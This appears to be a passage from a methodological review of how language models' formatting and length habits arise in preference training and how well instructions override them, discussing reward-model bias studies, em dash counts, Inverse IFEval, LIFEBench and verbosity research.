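Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested how little preference data it takes to bias a reward model toward formatting. They began with up to 71,600 preference pairs and removed every pair that contained bold type or lists. They then added a small number of pairs in which the two answers were identical except that the preferred one had the formatting. Finally, they gave each reward model 200 similar pairs and recorded how often it preferred the formatted version, which should be about 50% of the time for an unbiased model.

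| Biased pairs added | Prefers bold | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| none | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The largest addition in the table is about 500 pairs at most, and about 100 pairs raised the preference for lists by 20 points. With only 200 test pairs, the starting figure of 57.5% for bold is barely distinguishable from 50%, but the later increases are far too large to be due to chance.

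The added pairs were unusually effective training data because only formatting could explain their labels. In ordinary data, formatted answers also differ in content, so the same number of pairs would probably have a weaker effect. But ordinary data contain many more formatted answers. When Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on the full data, it preferred bold in 89.0% of test pairs and lists in 92.5%. After they deleted the pairs with formatting, these figures fell to 49.0% and 52.5%, which is good evidence that those pairs caused the bias. However, the deletion removed 57% of the data and made the reward model less accurate at judging quality.

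The team next used four of its reward models to train an assistant, Llama 3 8B Instruct, with DPO. The assistant wrote five answers to each prompt, and the highest-scoring answer was paired with the lowest-scoring one and labeled as preferred. This procedure can magnify a small bias. Suppose that 20% of answers contain a list, and that the reward model scores lists slightly higher but otherwise scores all five answers equally. At least one answer will contain a list for 67% of prompts, and an answer with a list will then be the preferred one. The pair records only which answer scored higher, so a tiny difference in score counts as much as a large one.

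Bold type and lists became more common in the assistant's answers with all four reward models, including the one whose training data contained neither. That reward model was built from Llama 3 8B Instruct, which already used both heavily, so removing them from the preference data may not have removed what the reward model had learned earlier.

Zhang and colleagues also compared offline training, which collects all the answers once at the start, with online training, in which the model keeps writing new answers for the reward model to score. After one online DPO round of 20,000 prompts, the formatting habit was about as strong as after offline DPO on all 60,000 prompts, and further rounds made it stronger. PPO, also an online method, produced a stronger habit than offline DPO too. Online training keeps rewarding whatever formatting appears in the model's newest answers, so the habit can keep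 growing as the model changes.

### Telling the explanations apart

A default might come from the training text, a real preference among raters, or an error that arises when a model maximizes an imperfect score. These explanations overlap, but they predict different results.

If the pretraining text is responsible for a feature, the base model should show that feature at a similar rate even when the examples in its prompt don't. The Mandarin construction was rarer in all five base models than after fine-tuning, and em dashes disappeared from Llama's output during tuning. In these cases, the pretraining text may have made the habit possible, but later training determined how common it became.

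Raters' preferences and reward-model errors are harder to separate, since both would produce a jump during preference training. A tester has to give people and the reward model the same pairs of answers, which differ as far as possible only in the feature being tested, and compare their choices. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this with four reward models and 100 pairs per feature. On structured answers, such as lists, the models disagreed with the majority of human raters in only about 15% of cases, and people chose the structured version about as often as the models did. Disagreement was much higher for length. For the questions in this study, the preference for lists therefore looks like a real human preference, while the preference for longer answers came partly from reward-model error.

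Defaults also depend on whether people or a model rated the answers in the preference data. Zhang and colleagues found that both people and GPT-4 tended to prefer longer answers, bold type and lists, but GPT-4's preferences were usually stronger. GPT-4 also favoured emoji and links, which people did not. A default learned from a model's ratings may therefore reflect preferences that few readers share.

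Even when people and the reward model agree on every pair, the final assistant can use a feature too often, as the calculation with 55% of raters showed. Someone who likes a list in most answers may not want one in all of them. To detect this, testers need to show people the finished model's answers alongside versions without the feature, for several types of request. If people often prefer the plain version but the model almost never writes it, training has exaggerated the raters' preference.

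## Testing whether a formatting instruction overrides a default

Knowing where a habit came from doesn't show how easily an instruction can change it. To find out, a tester gives the model the same tasks in three versions: with no style instruction, with an instruction that asks for the feature, and with an instruction that forbids it. The rest of the prompt and the settings stay the same. The instruction effect is then a simple subtraction:

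instruction effect = rate with the instruction − rate without it

In an invented example, a model answers 100 questions in each version.

| Prompt | Answers with bullet points | Compliance | Instruction effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No style instruction | 80% | | |
| "Use bullet points" | 98% | 98% | +18 points |
| "Do not use bullet points" | 15% | 85% | −65 points |

The request for bullet points had a higher compliance rate than the ban on them, but the ban changed more answers. Without either instruction, 80 answers in 100 would have contained bullet points, so the request changed about 18 answers and the ban about 65. Compliance is still the right measure for someone who needs answers without bullet points and doesn't care why they lack them.

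The default rate of bullet points limits how much an instruction can change it. Here the request could add at most 20 points and the ban could remove at most 80, and both effects came close to those limits. A ban can have almost no effect on a model that rarely uses bullet points unasked. With 100 independent answers per version, the 95% margins of sampling error are about ±8 points for the request's effect and ±11 for the ban's.

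An average can also hide which answers changed. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) addresses a similar problem in tasks that have a correct answer. It uses only the questions that a model answers correctly under a normal instruction, then counts how often the model still gives the correct answer when told to deviate from it. This excludes questions the model can't solve, where a wrong answer could be mistaken for following the instruction.

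The equivalent for formatting is to take the questions that the model answers with bullet points when it has no formatting instruction, and count how many it still answers with bullet points under the ban. In the invented example, this is 15 out of 80, or about 19%, provided the ban never adds bullet points. To choose these questions, a tester should collect several answers to each one without the ban.

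### Removing Markdown and em dashes from essays

*The Last Fingerprint*, which the independent researcher E. M. Freeburg published in March 2026, used two of the three versions. Twelve models wrote a 1,000-word essay on each of ten everyday topics, first with no style instruction and then with an instruction to write only flowing paragraphs, without Markdown, headings, bullet points, bold type or lists. Neither version asked for formatting. Rate limits restricted Gemini 2.5 Pro to three topics.

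Freeburg counted headings, bullet points, bold type and numbered lists together as Markdown features, and counted em dashes separately. The instruction didn't mention em dashes. All figures are per 1,000 words.

| Model | Markdown, no instruction | Markdown, prose only | Em dashes, no instruction | Em dashes, prose only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 6.27 | 0 | 10.62 | 9.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.96 | 0 | 9.09 | 0.19 |
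| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.15 | 0 | 8.29 | 1.31 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 5.36 | 0.9 | 7.51 | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.47 | 0 | 6.95 | 5.41 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 6.03 | 0 | 4.16 | 4.23 |
| GPT-4o | 5.38 | 0 | 4.12 | 2.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 | 0 | 3.53 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 0 | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.06 | 0 | 1.28 | 1.48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1.91 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

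GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B used no Markdown even without the instruction, so their zeros aren't evidence that the instruction had an effect. Of the other ten models, nine dropped Markdown completely and Claude Haiku 3.5 dropped most of it. However, the test was fairly easy, because essays normally consist of paragraphs and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged only about one Markdown feature per essay by default.

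A model could follow the instruction without removing any em dashes, so the changes in the em dash columns are a side effect. Em dash use fell by about 80% or more in the three Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, but by less than half in GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3. Eight published essays by people averaged 3.23 em dashes per 1,000 words and ranged from 0.33 to 17.12. GPT-4.1's rate is well above that average but within that range.

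A second experiment repeated both versions with four of the models and added a third, which also forbade em dashes.

| Em dashes per 1,000 words | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek V3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 11.51 | 8.66 | 8.46 | 0.75 |
| No Markdown | 8.20 | 4.75 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| No Markdown or em dashes | 3.86 | 1.57 | 0 | 0 |

The difference between the last two rows is the effect of the em dash ban itself. In GPT-4.1 the ban removed about half of the em dashes that remained, but the average essay still had nearly four. Testers should also report the share of essays with no em dashes, because the same average could result from most essays breaking the ban or from a few breaking it many times. GPT-4.1 did worse in a smaller test with 5,000-word essays on three topics. Under the ban it used 6.97 em dashes per 1,000 words, or about 65 in total, while Claude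 Opus 4.6 used none.

The versions repeated in both experiments also show roughly how noisy the results are. With no instruction, DeepSeek V3 rose from 6.95 em dashes per 1,000 words in the first experiment to 8.66 in the second, while GPT-5.4 fell from 1.43 to 0.75. The Markdown ban reduced GPT-4.1's em dashes by 14% in the first experiment and 29% in the second. The contrast between GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 is far too large for this noise to explain, but ten essays per version are too few to establish exact percentages.

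### Why some models kept their em dashes

Freeburg traces em dashes back to Markdown in the training text. In Markdown, a hyphen can mark the start of a list item, and a row of hyphens can mark a break between sections. If a model has learned to mark boundaries this way, an instruction to write prose rules out headings and bullet points but still allows the em dash, because it is also ordinary punctuation. On this account, later training strengthens or weakens the tendency, which would explain the differences between developers' models.

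The results fit this account, but they also fit a simpler one, that GPT-4.1 removed headings, bullet points, bold type and lists because the instruction named them. Freeburg concedes that the em dash has no function in Markdown.

A rival explanation for why models use em dashes at all, suggested by the writer Sean Goedecke, is that they learned the habit from digitised nineteenth-century books, which contain many of them. Another possibility is that raters reward em dashes because they make prose sound educated. Freeburg replies that this wouldn't explain why models keep using em dashes under the prose instruction but drop semicolons, which also sound educated. But the experiments counted only em dashes and Markdown, so they provide no evidence about semicolons. Counting other punctuation in the same essays would be an easy way to test the reply.

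The only direct evidence about training comes from comparing the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The base model produced four em dashes in 8,186 words, and the tuned model produced none in 9,241. If both used em dashes at the same rate, all four would appear in the base model's text about one time in twenty. The tuned model also produced none in the main experiment, so its zero is more reliable than this comparison suggests. However, four em dashes are very little evidence of a tendency learned from Markdown.

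Later training also reduced Llama's Markdown features, from 28 to 5. The explanation needs a case in which later training increases em dashes, and testing for one would require base versions of models such as GPT-4.1, which aren't public. The account is hard to refute, because a high rate can be explained by training that strengthened the tendency and a low rate by training that weakened it. Freeburg acknowledges this and proposes testing a model trained mainly on books or speech transcripts, which should use few em dashes if the account is right. The work has a single author, which matters little for the counts, since others can repeat them, but matters more for the choice between explanations.

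### Instructions that reverse training conventions

*Inverse IFEval* (September 2025) covers a wider range of instructions and reports much lower compliance. It has eight types of instruction that go against conventions in fine-tuning data:

- point out that a question is faulty, for example because none of the options is correct
- include a set number of typing errors
- write code without comments
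- avoid conventional formatting
- answer some easy questions wrongly on purpose
- answer a simple question that resembles a well-known puzzle
- follow an instruction that changes partway through the prompt
- answer from a text that contains a false statement, without correcting it

Experts wrote the first questions, language models generated more, and reviewers checked them. The final set had 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese. A model judge graded the answers, and the team raised its accuracy against human-verified scores from 88% to 98% by choosing the best judge for each question type and improving its instructions.

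The table shows English scores out of 100 for the two types that concern layout and code.

| Model | Unconventional formatting | Code without comments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-high | 72.73 | 83.74 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71.72 | 84.96 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | 57.91 | 79.67 |
| Claude 4 Opus, thinking | 47.47 | 80.08 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.78 | 82.93 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 31.31 | 75.61 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct | 21.72 | 85.37 |
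| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 15.99 | 76.42 |

These two columns may have the wrong labels. According to the dataset description, each language has 41 formatting questions and 99 about code without comments. Weighting GPT-5-high's eight category scores by the published counts gives an overall score of 74.98, but the paper reports 73.72. Swapping the two counts gives exactly 73.72 and also reproduces Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct's overall score to within rounding.

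So either the dataset description swaps the counts or the results table swaps the scores. If the table is wrong, GPT-5-high's formatting score is 83.74 and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct's is 76.42. The questions are public, so counting them would show which is wrong.

The labels also affect what the study shows about reasoning. In the published English results, the thinking version of Qwen3-30B-A3B scores about twice as high on formatting as the instruct version, which answers without extended reasoning. The thinking version also scores higher in Chinese, at 42.42 versus 28.28. The team attributes the gap to reasoning, which it says helps the model depart from patterns it learned in fine-tuning. If the labels were exchanged, the thinking version would have no advantage on formatting in English.

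Even with the right labels, the scores measure compliance, not the effect of the instruction, because the team didn't collect answers to the same questions without the unusual instruction. A formatting score of 16 could come from a model that obeys the ban 16% of the time, or from one that ignores it and would write 16% of its answers in the required form anyway.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

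Both studies tested GPT-4.1. It removed all Markdown from its essays when Freeburg asked for prose, but scored only 44.78 on formatting in *Inverse IFEval*. If the labels are wrong, its formatting score is 82.93 and most of the disagreement disappears. Even if the labels are right, differences between the tests could explain much of it.

Freeburg's experiment and *Inverse IFEval* differ in how many separate demands an answer has to meet. Freeburg's instruction names several forbidden features, but together they amount to a ban on Markdown, which an ordinary essay in paragraphs obeys. A typical question in *Inverse IFEval* asks for ten pieces of fitness advice in a single paragraph, with no numbered or bulleted list. An answer that avoids both kinds of list but starts a new paragraph fails. Claude 4 Opus failed in this way when it had to describe a travel plan without a list or separate sections,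 because it wrote prose in several paragraphs. The same answer would have counted as a complete success in Freeburg's essay experiment.

Gao and colleagues tested how combining formatting requirements affects a model's compliance. They gave Qwen3.6-27B 5,000 instructions with three formatting requirements each, and also gave it each requirement separately. The model met about 89% of the separate requirements. Multiplying the probabilities for each group of three predicts that it would meet all three 70.5% of the time, but it did so for 64.4% of the combined instructions. Most of the drop from 89% occurs because an answer with three requirements has three chances to fail. Having to meet them all in one answer lowered the rate by another six points.

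The tasks also differ in how strongly they call for a list. An essay on an everyday topic doesn't call for one, but many questions in *Inverse IFEval* do. One asks for at least 23 high-protein foods, with the health benefits of each, and forbids "bullet point format". GPT-OSS-120B produced a numbered list. *Inverse IFEval* counted this as a failure, but a reader who takes "bullet point" literally could accept it. A test should therefore specify whether numbered lists count as bullet points.

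A formatting instruction can also be rare without opposing a strong default. Few people want ten pieces of advice in one unbroken paragraph, and the team doesn't claim that its instructions are useful in practice. It chose them to differ from the examples in fine-tuning data, so a model could fail because the usual format is a strong default or because it has had little training on the unusual one.

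### Results from models released in 2026

Newer models still fail many detailed formatting instructions, especially when several are combined. Gao and colleagues gave ten models the same 5,000 instructions and compared each requirement with the model's unconstrained answer to the same question. Many requirements recur in several instructions about the same question. For example, a ban on bullet points might appear once with a request for headings and once with a rule about the ending. They counted a default as corrected only if the model met the requirement that conflicted with it every time that requirement appeared.

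| Model | All three requirements met | One default corrected every time | Three defaults corrected every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 82.8% | 80.2% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.0% | 78.6% | 46.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.1% | 78.3% | 43.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66.4% | 65.8% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.1% | 63.7% | 22.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 51.8% | 62.0% | 20.6% |

The standard in the last two columns is demanding. In the column for one default, each requirement appeared in about four instructions on average. A model that met it 95% of the time, independently in each answer, would succeed in all four about 81% of the time, which is close to Kimi K3's result. The scores are also lower than they would be for typical requests, because the team discarded the instructions that models followed most easily. All the remaining instructions could be followed, since the team had an example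 answer for each that met all three requirements.

A model that obeys a simple ban may still fail to follow more detailed instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 removed all Markdown and, when told to, every em dash from its essays, but it met all three requirements of the more detailed instructions only 60.1% of the time. One of these instructions asks for exactly two named headings, one numbered line under each, one phrase in double quotation marks and one remark in parentheses. A model can easily get one such detail wrong even if none of its defaults conflict with it.

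The table doesn't give the instruction effect. With only one unconstrained answer per question, some of the features might have changed without the instruction.

Huang and colleagues found that coding agents followed rules about the form of their output less often than any other kind of rule. Twelve models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, followed 70.9% of these rules, compared with 82.6% of numerical limits, and no model reached 79% on output rules. Overall, models broke 23.8% of the rules that required an action or set a minimum, and 20.8% of those that forbade an action or set a maximum. The exact percentages are uncertain because most verdicts relied on a model judge.

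### Telling habit, rarity and difficulty apart

When a model fails to follow a formatting instruction, it may have a strong default for another format, its training data may have included few similar requests, or the requested format may make the task itself harder. Testing each explanation requires a different comparison.

When a model breaks a ban on a formatting feature, its default is the likely cause if it often uses that feature unasked but follows equally detailed instructions about other features. To check whether the model fails because the instruction is unusual, the tester can add an equally unusual request that opposes no default, such as a blank line after every second sentence. If the model fails this request as often as it breaks the ban, the default isn't needed to explain the failures. To check whether the layout itself is too difficult, the tester can supply a finished answer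 in list form and ask the model only to turn it into one paragraph. If the model succeeds, it can produce the layout when it doesn't also have to work out the content.

Another way to test whether a model is unable to follow an instruction is to give it repeated attempts. *Inverse IFEval* sampled 32 answers to each question from five models and counted only the best one. Four of the models averaged close to 90 or higher across all eight types, which suggests that they can usually produce an acceptable answer but don't do so reliably.

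This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model that succeeds in 10% of attempts has a 97% chance of at least one success in 32. The judge's errors also accumulate. If it wrongly passed 2% of bad answers, a question with 32 bad answers would have a 48% chance of at least one pass.

A model can also follow a format correctly and do the task worse because of it. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are Biased Towards Output Formats!*, separated these two problems by recording whether an answer follows the format and whether its content is correct. They tested four models on 15 formats, such as putting the final answer in bold or writing a list in Python, a programming language. Counting only correct answers in the right format would make a model look less knowledgeable whenever it misses the format, so they divide by the share of answers that follow it:

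estimated accuracy = share both correct and in the right format / share in the right format

Suppose 50 of 100 answers follow the format and 40 of those are correct. The estimated accuracy is 40 / 50, or 80%. This estimate relies on the other 50 answers being correct just as often, which may not be true if harder questions also cause more formatting mistakes.

On multiple-choice questions, the estimated accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model averaged 58.69% when it had to give the letter of its choice and 4.22% when it had to write out the choice. The gap for the version of ChatGPT in the study was 19.03 points. Do and colleagues suspect that training made some formats more familiar than others. But Mistral's 4.22% is far below chance, so the scoring program may have failed to recognise many correct answers. Before concluding that a format makes a model less accurate, a tester should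 read a sample of the answers marked wrong.

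## Testing length instructions and telling preference from inability

A model can obey a ban on bullet points without counting anything, but to obey a limit such as "at most 50 words" it has to keep some track of how much it has written. If the answer runs to 80 words, the instruction may have only partly overcome a default preference for long answers, or the model may be unable to track its own length. A compliance score doesn't distinguish between these causes, and neither do measurements of excess length like those of Borisov and colleagues, whose prompts contained no limit.

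### Why length is hard to control

A model writes one token at a time until it produces a special end marker. Nothing in this process counts words, so the model has to work out the count from the text so far, which is part of its input at every step. *How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) cites proofs that transformers, the kind of network behind these models, struggle to count exactly. One word may also take several tokens, which complicates the count. The model can't go back and shorten what it has written, so it has to begin closing the answer before it reaches the limit.

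Some length instructions hardly test whether a model can control the length of its answers. A one-sentence answer satisfies "at most 200 words", and a very long one satisfies "at least 200 words", without any counting. A model with a short default therefore tends to meet maximums, because its usual answers are already under the limit, and to miss minimums. A model with a long default tends to do the reverse. Only an exact target penalises both answers that are too long and answers that are too short.

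The tester also has to decide what counts as a word. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) splits the answer at spaces and leaves headings and Markdown in, so the hash sign in front of a heading counts as a word. This makes little difference when the limit is 500 words, but it can cause an answer to fail when the instruction asks for exactly 20 words.

### Plotting delivered against requested length

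In a more informative test, the tester measures the default length by asking for answers without a length instruction, then requests several exact lengths well below and well above it, repeating each request several times, and plots delivered length against requested length. Answers of exactly the requested length lie on the diagonal.

In this invented example, two models each write about 200 words by default. The miss is how far the length is from the target on average, over or under, as a percentage of the target.

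| Requested words | Model A, average | Model A, miss | Model B, average | Model B, miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80 | 60% | 50 | 4% |
| 100 | 125 | 25% | 101 | 6% |
| 200 | 200 | 5% | 198 | 10% |
| 400 | 320 | 20% | 405 | 15% |
| 800 | 500 | 38% | 790 | 23% |

Model A writes too much when the request is below 200 words and too little when it is above. Its errors lean towards 200 words from both sides, which suggests that it prefers that length. Model B is right on average, but its individual answers vary more as the target grows, which suggests that it can't track length accurately. This variation should be measured as a percentage of the target, because a constant error of 5% would also grow when measured in words.

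The table doesn't establish whether the errors come from preference or inability, though. A model that couldn't track how much it had written might fall back on its usual length whatever the request, and its results would look like an extreme version of Model A's. Model B's errors might reflect a lack of long examples in its training rather than trouble with counting. Some questions may also offer too little material for 800 words.

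Three further comparisons help tell preference from inability. In the first, the tester requests 200 words on a question the model usually answers in 60 and on one it usually answers in 600. A pull towards the default should make the first answer too short and the second too long, while counting errors should be similar in both. But a model that falls back on its usual length because it can't count would show the same pattern, so the other two comparisons test counting itself.

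One way to tell preference from inability is to request the same length in different units, such as words and tokens. A preference for longer answers should affect both requests equally, so it would be hard to explain a difference in accuracy between them by preference alone. In *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B Instruct kept to word limits better than to token limits, and it also estimated the length of its own text much better in words than in tokens. *From Sub-Ability Diagnosis to Human-Aligned Generation* (2025) likewise found that models perceive words better than tokens, and traced length errors to mistakes in identifying and counting units.

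Another way to tell preference from inability is to have the model count visibly. *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025) has the model write countdown markers into its text, and *Plan-and-Write* (2025) has it count words while drafting and then produce a clean version. If the length errors disappear with a visible count, the model was probably trying to meet the target but miscounting. If it continues to 80 words after its own count has reached a 50-word target, inability to count is a poor explanation.

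### LIFEBench

*LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest set of data of this kind. It tests 26 models on 360 tasks in English and Chinese, covering question answering, summarisation, reasoning and creative writing. Each task has ten target lengths, doubling from 16 to 8,192 words (characters in Chinese). Each target is used in three separate prompts, as an exact length, a maximum or a minimum, which gives 10,800 prompts in total.

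They first calculate the deviation D, the difference between the actual and requested length divided by the requested length. For exact targets, the score is

100 × e^(5D) if the answer is too short, and 100 × e^(−2D) if it is too long

An answer 10% too short scores 61, and one 10% too long scores 82. The team penalises short answers more because a user can cut extra text but has to write missing text. When the instruction sets a maximum or minimum length, any answer within the limit scores 100. The paper's example for an answer 50% too long gives 22.3, which fits a factor of 3 in the exponent instead of the stated 2, so the published code is worth checking before recomputing the scores.

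| Model | Exact | Ceiling | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 75.4 | 99.5 | 97.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 61.3 | 96.5 | 93.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.0 | 96.1 | 95.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.4 | 96.8 | 90.1 |
| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 97.0 | 72.6 |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 48.7 | 99.9 | 89.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 38.1 | 82.3 | 71.8 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 26.7 | 85.9 | 63.0 |

Only three of the 26 models scored at least 60 when given an exact length, while 19 scored above 90 when given a maximum length. Doubao scored highest on maximum lengths, but this isn't good evidence that it can count. When asked for exactly 16 words in English, it wrote 41% too few on average, and an answer that short would also satisfy a 16-word maximum.

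The paper also reports how far the models' outputs were above or below each target length on average, so readers can calculate how many words the models wrote. These figures are rounded averages for English tasks with exact targets.

| Requested | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15 | 23 | 17 | 16 |
| 64 | 67 | 61 | 65 | 65 |
| 256 | 290 | 260 | 270 | 260 |
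| 512 | 560 | 480 | 650 | 520 |
| 1,024 | 950 | 890 | 1,540 | 1,080 |
| 2,048 | 1,110 | 1,580 | 2,810 | 2,190 |
| 4,096 | 1,020 | 2,620 | 4,790 | 4,260 |
| 8,192 | 980 | 4,260 | 6,800 | 1,640 |

For targets up to 256 words, the average lengths are mostly close to the target, so all of these models can write short answers. But answers that are too long and too short can cancel out in an average. GPT-4o's average for the 64-word target is only 4% too high, but across both languages its individual answers missed that target by 13% on average.

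GPT-4o wrote about 1,000 words whether the request was for 1,024 or 8,192. A model that only miscounted words would probably still write more when asked for eight times as many. The output limit of 16,384 tokens also left enough room for the longer response. GPT-4o seems to have a habitual maximum, which also explains why it scored a perfect 100 whenever it was asked for at most 1,024 words or any higher limit, but only 1.9 when asked for at least 8,192.

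Training can raise a model's maximum output length. When asked for exactly 8,192 words, LongWriter-GLM4-9B, a model adapted for long texts, scored 33.7, compared with 1.6 for GLM-4-9B-Chat. It did worse than GLM-4-9B-Chat on very short targets, scoring 35.6 against 52.6 at 16 words.

o3-mini was accurate up to 4,096 words and then collapsed. But when the instruction was "at least 8,192 words", its average shortfall was only 12%, so it was able to write at that length. Refusals probably explain part of the collapse. The team quotes one in which o3-mini apologises and says that it can't produce so long an output, and found that refusals and openly partial answers averaged more than 10% of responses at this length. A tester should count these separately, because averaging a few dozen words of apology with full-length answers gives a number that describes neither.

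Claude 3.7 Sonnet's shortfall grew from 6% when asked for 512 words to 48% when asked for 8,192. It may have lost track of its length, although random counting errors should fall on both sides of the target. A model that consistently overestimated how much it had written would stop early every time. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues asked the LIFEBench models to end each answer with its actual word count. Most models reported a number closer to the requested length than to the actual one, and GLM-4-9B-Chat reported the requested number even when its answer was far from that length. The models may therefore have copied the number from the instruction, so their reports are weak evidence of the length they had tracked.

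A better test in the same paper had models insert a marker after every 100 words. o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking kept the intervals close to 100 words at all lengths, while Qwen2.5 7B's ranged from 50 to 800. The first two also scored best on exact targets, as expected if counting ability matters.

LIFEBench has no condition without a length instruction, so it doesn't show each model's default length. Even so, neither a single pull towards the default nor a single limit on counting can explain all four columns.

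### Newer tests and the wording of the request

The LIFEBench scores are for models from 2024 and early 2025 and shouldn't be applied to current assistants. *Length Value Model* (2026) reuses the tasks with limits in tokens, so its scores aren't comparable with the originals. For 2026 models, the closest evidence is how often the coding agents in Huang and colleagues' study kept to numerical limits, but that is a poor guide to length control in a 2,000-word essay.

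A test that uses only one phrasing of a length request can underrate a model's ability. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* compares six natural ways of asking for the same exact word count, in up to thirteen models. *BeLLMan* (2025) had models summarise 100 research papers, ten times each, at requested lengths from 100 to 1,000 words. Larger models in a family generally came closer to the requested length. With Gemma 3 27B, the team tried three phrasings, and "summarize in exactly N words" worked best.

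### How often models broke ceilings in 2024

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), by Yuan and colleagues, based its length limits on how long models' answers are by default. The team collected answers from GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large to 802 general requests with no length instruction. For each request, they used the word count of the shortest of the three answers as the limit, then prompted for an answer of that many words or fewer.

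| Model | Answers over the limit | Average words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 49.3% | 187 |
| GPT-4o | 39.0% | 180 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 37.0% | 183 |
| Mistral Large | 17.6% | 158 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 10.2% | 154 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 7.0% | 145 |

Staying under a maximum length doesn't show that a model can count words. Llama 3 8B, the smallest model in the table, broke the fewest limits, but it also wrote the shortest answers on average and may have kept a wider margin below the limit. The limits may also have been easier for Mistral Large, because whenever its answer without a length instruction was the shortest of the three, the limit was simply its default length.

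Staying under the length limit didn't guarantee a good answer. Each answer was compared with the shortest of the three original answers and lost automatically if it exceeded the limit. Llama 3 8B won only 22.5% of these comparisons, while GPT-4o won 35.7% despite many automatic losses.

The Llama 3 8B base model broke 71.6% of its length limits, with answers averaging 1,935 words. Most of the ability to stay within a limit therefore came from later training. The violation rates don't show how far the answers overshot, because a 51-word answer and a 500-word answer both count as one violation of a 50-word limit.

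### Extra words when the model is unsure

A model may also write too much because it lacks the answer. In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) tested 14 models on five sets of questions whose correct answers have at most three words. They prompted each model to be as concise as possible and to use a single phrase if it could. They counted any answer longer than three tokens as verbose and called this failure verbosity compensation.

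Every model gave some verbose answers on every question set. GPT-4o was verbose in 29.4% of its answers on average, ranging from 15.0% on general knowledge questions to 50.4% on questions about books and films. Llama 3 70B had the lowest average, at 13.6%. The three-token limit is strict, since an unusual name can take more, but the team inspected 30 samples from each set and judged the answers that exceeded it to be verbose.

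Some of the extra words were hedges. When asked which costumes the teenagers in a story have to wear, one model listed "Pig, donkey, rabbit", although the answer was bunny costumes. Other responses repeated the question, gave a vague answer such as "It is very large", or added details and formatting.

Verbose answers usually scored lower than concise ones, even though the team scored each answer by the share of the correct answer's words that it contained, which favours longer answers. On questions about research papers, concise answers averaged 62.8% and verbose ones 42.4%. Across all models and question sets, the gap averaged about 12 points. There were exceptions, such as Claude 3 Haiku, whose verbose answers scored 9 points higher on one question set.

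In the four models checked for uncertainty, longer answers were associated with greater uncertainty. The team measured uncertainty in the three open models by how low a probability each assigned to its own words, and in the closed model by how much its answers to the same question differed. They also examined first-token probabilities. When the model was uncertain, no informative word had a clearly higher probability than the others, so it was more likely to start with a safe word, such as one from the question, and then had to finish the sentence.

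This mechanism would produce extra words even in a model that could count perfectly and had no general preference for long answers. The evidence is a correlation, though, and difficult questions could cause both the uncertainty and the longer answers. When a model breaks a short limit, a tester can check whether it does so more often on questions it also gets wrong. If so, repeating the test with questions it answers reliably will better measure how it responds to the length instruction.

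### What a model represents about its remaining length

Merzouk and colleagues tested whether a model's internal state contains information about the length of its answer. At every token, each layer of a model produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. The team trained a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of these numbers, to predict how many tokens of the answer were still to come. They used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and seven sets of prompts, and left the models unchanged.

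On school mathematics problems, the probe's estimate of the length remaining in Llama 3.1 8B's answer was off by 37 tokens on average, compared with 70 for guessing the same typical value every time. Some of the information was present before the answer began. A probe on the hidden state at the end of the prompt predicted the total length with an error of 42 tokens, compared with 59 for a constant guess. A simpler program that used only the prompt's words and length had an error of 51, so about half of the improvement could have come from visible features of the question.

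To test whether the direction found by the probe affects writing, the team added it to one layer's hidden states during generation. Average length was 227 tokens without this change and ranged from 155 to 283 with it, depending on the sign and strength. They didn't try a random direction for comparison or check whether the mathematics was still correct. They say the result doesn't show that the model uses this estimate without the intervention.

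The prompts for these problems contained no length limit, so the probe estimated how long the answer would be by default. A model could represent that well and still be unable to match a requested length. An error of 37 tokens is also too large to keep to a 50-word limit. The study gives some evidence that models have information about their length, but it doesn't show that they can count.

### Whether reasoning before answering helps

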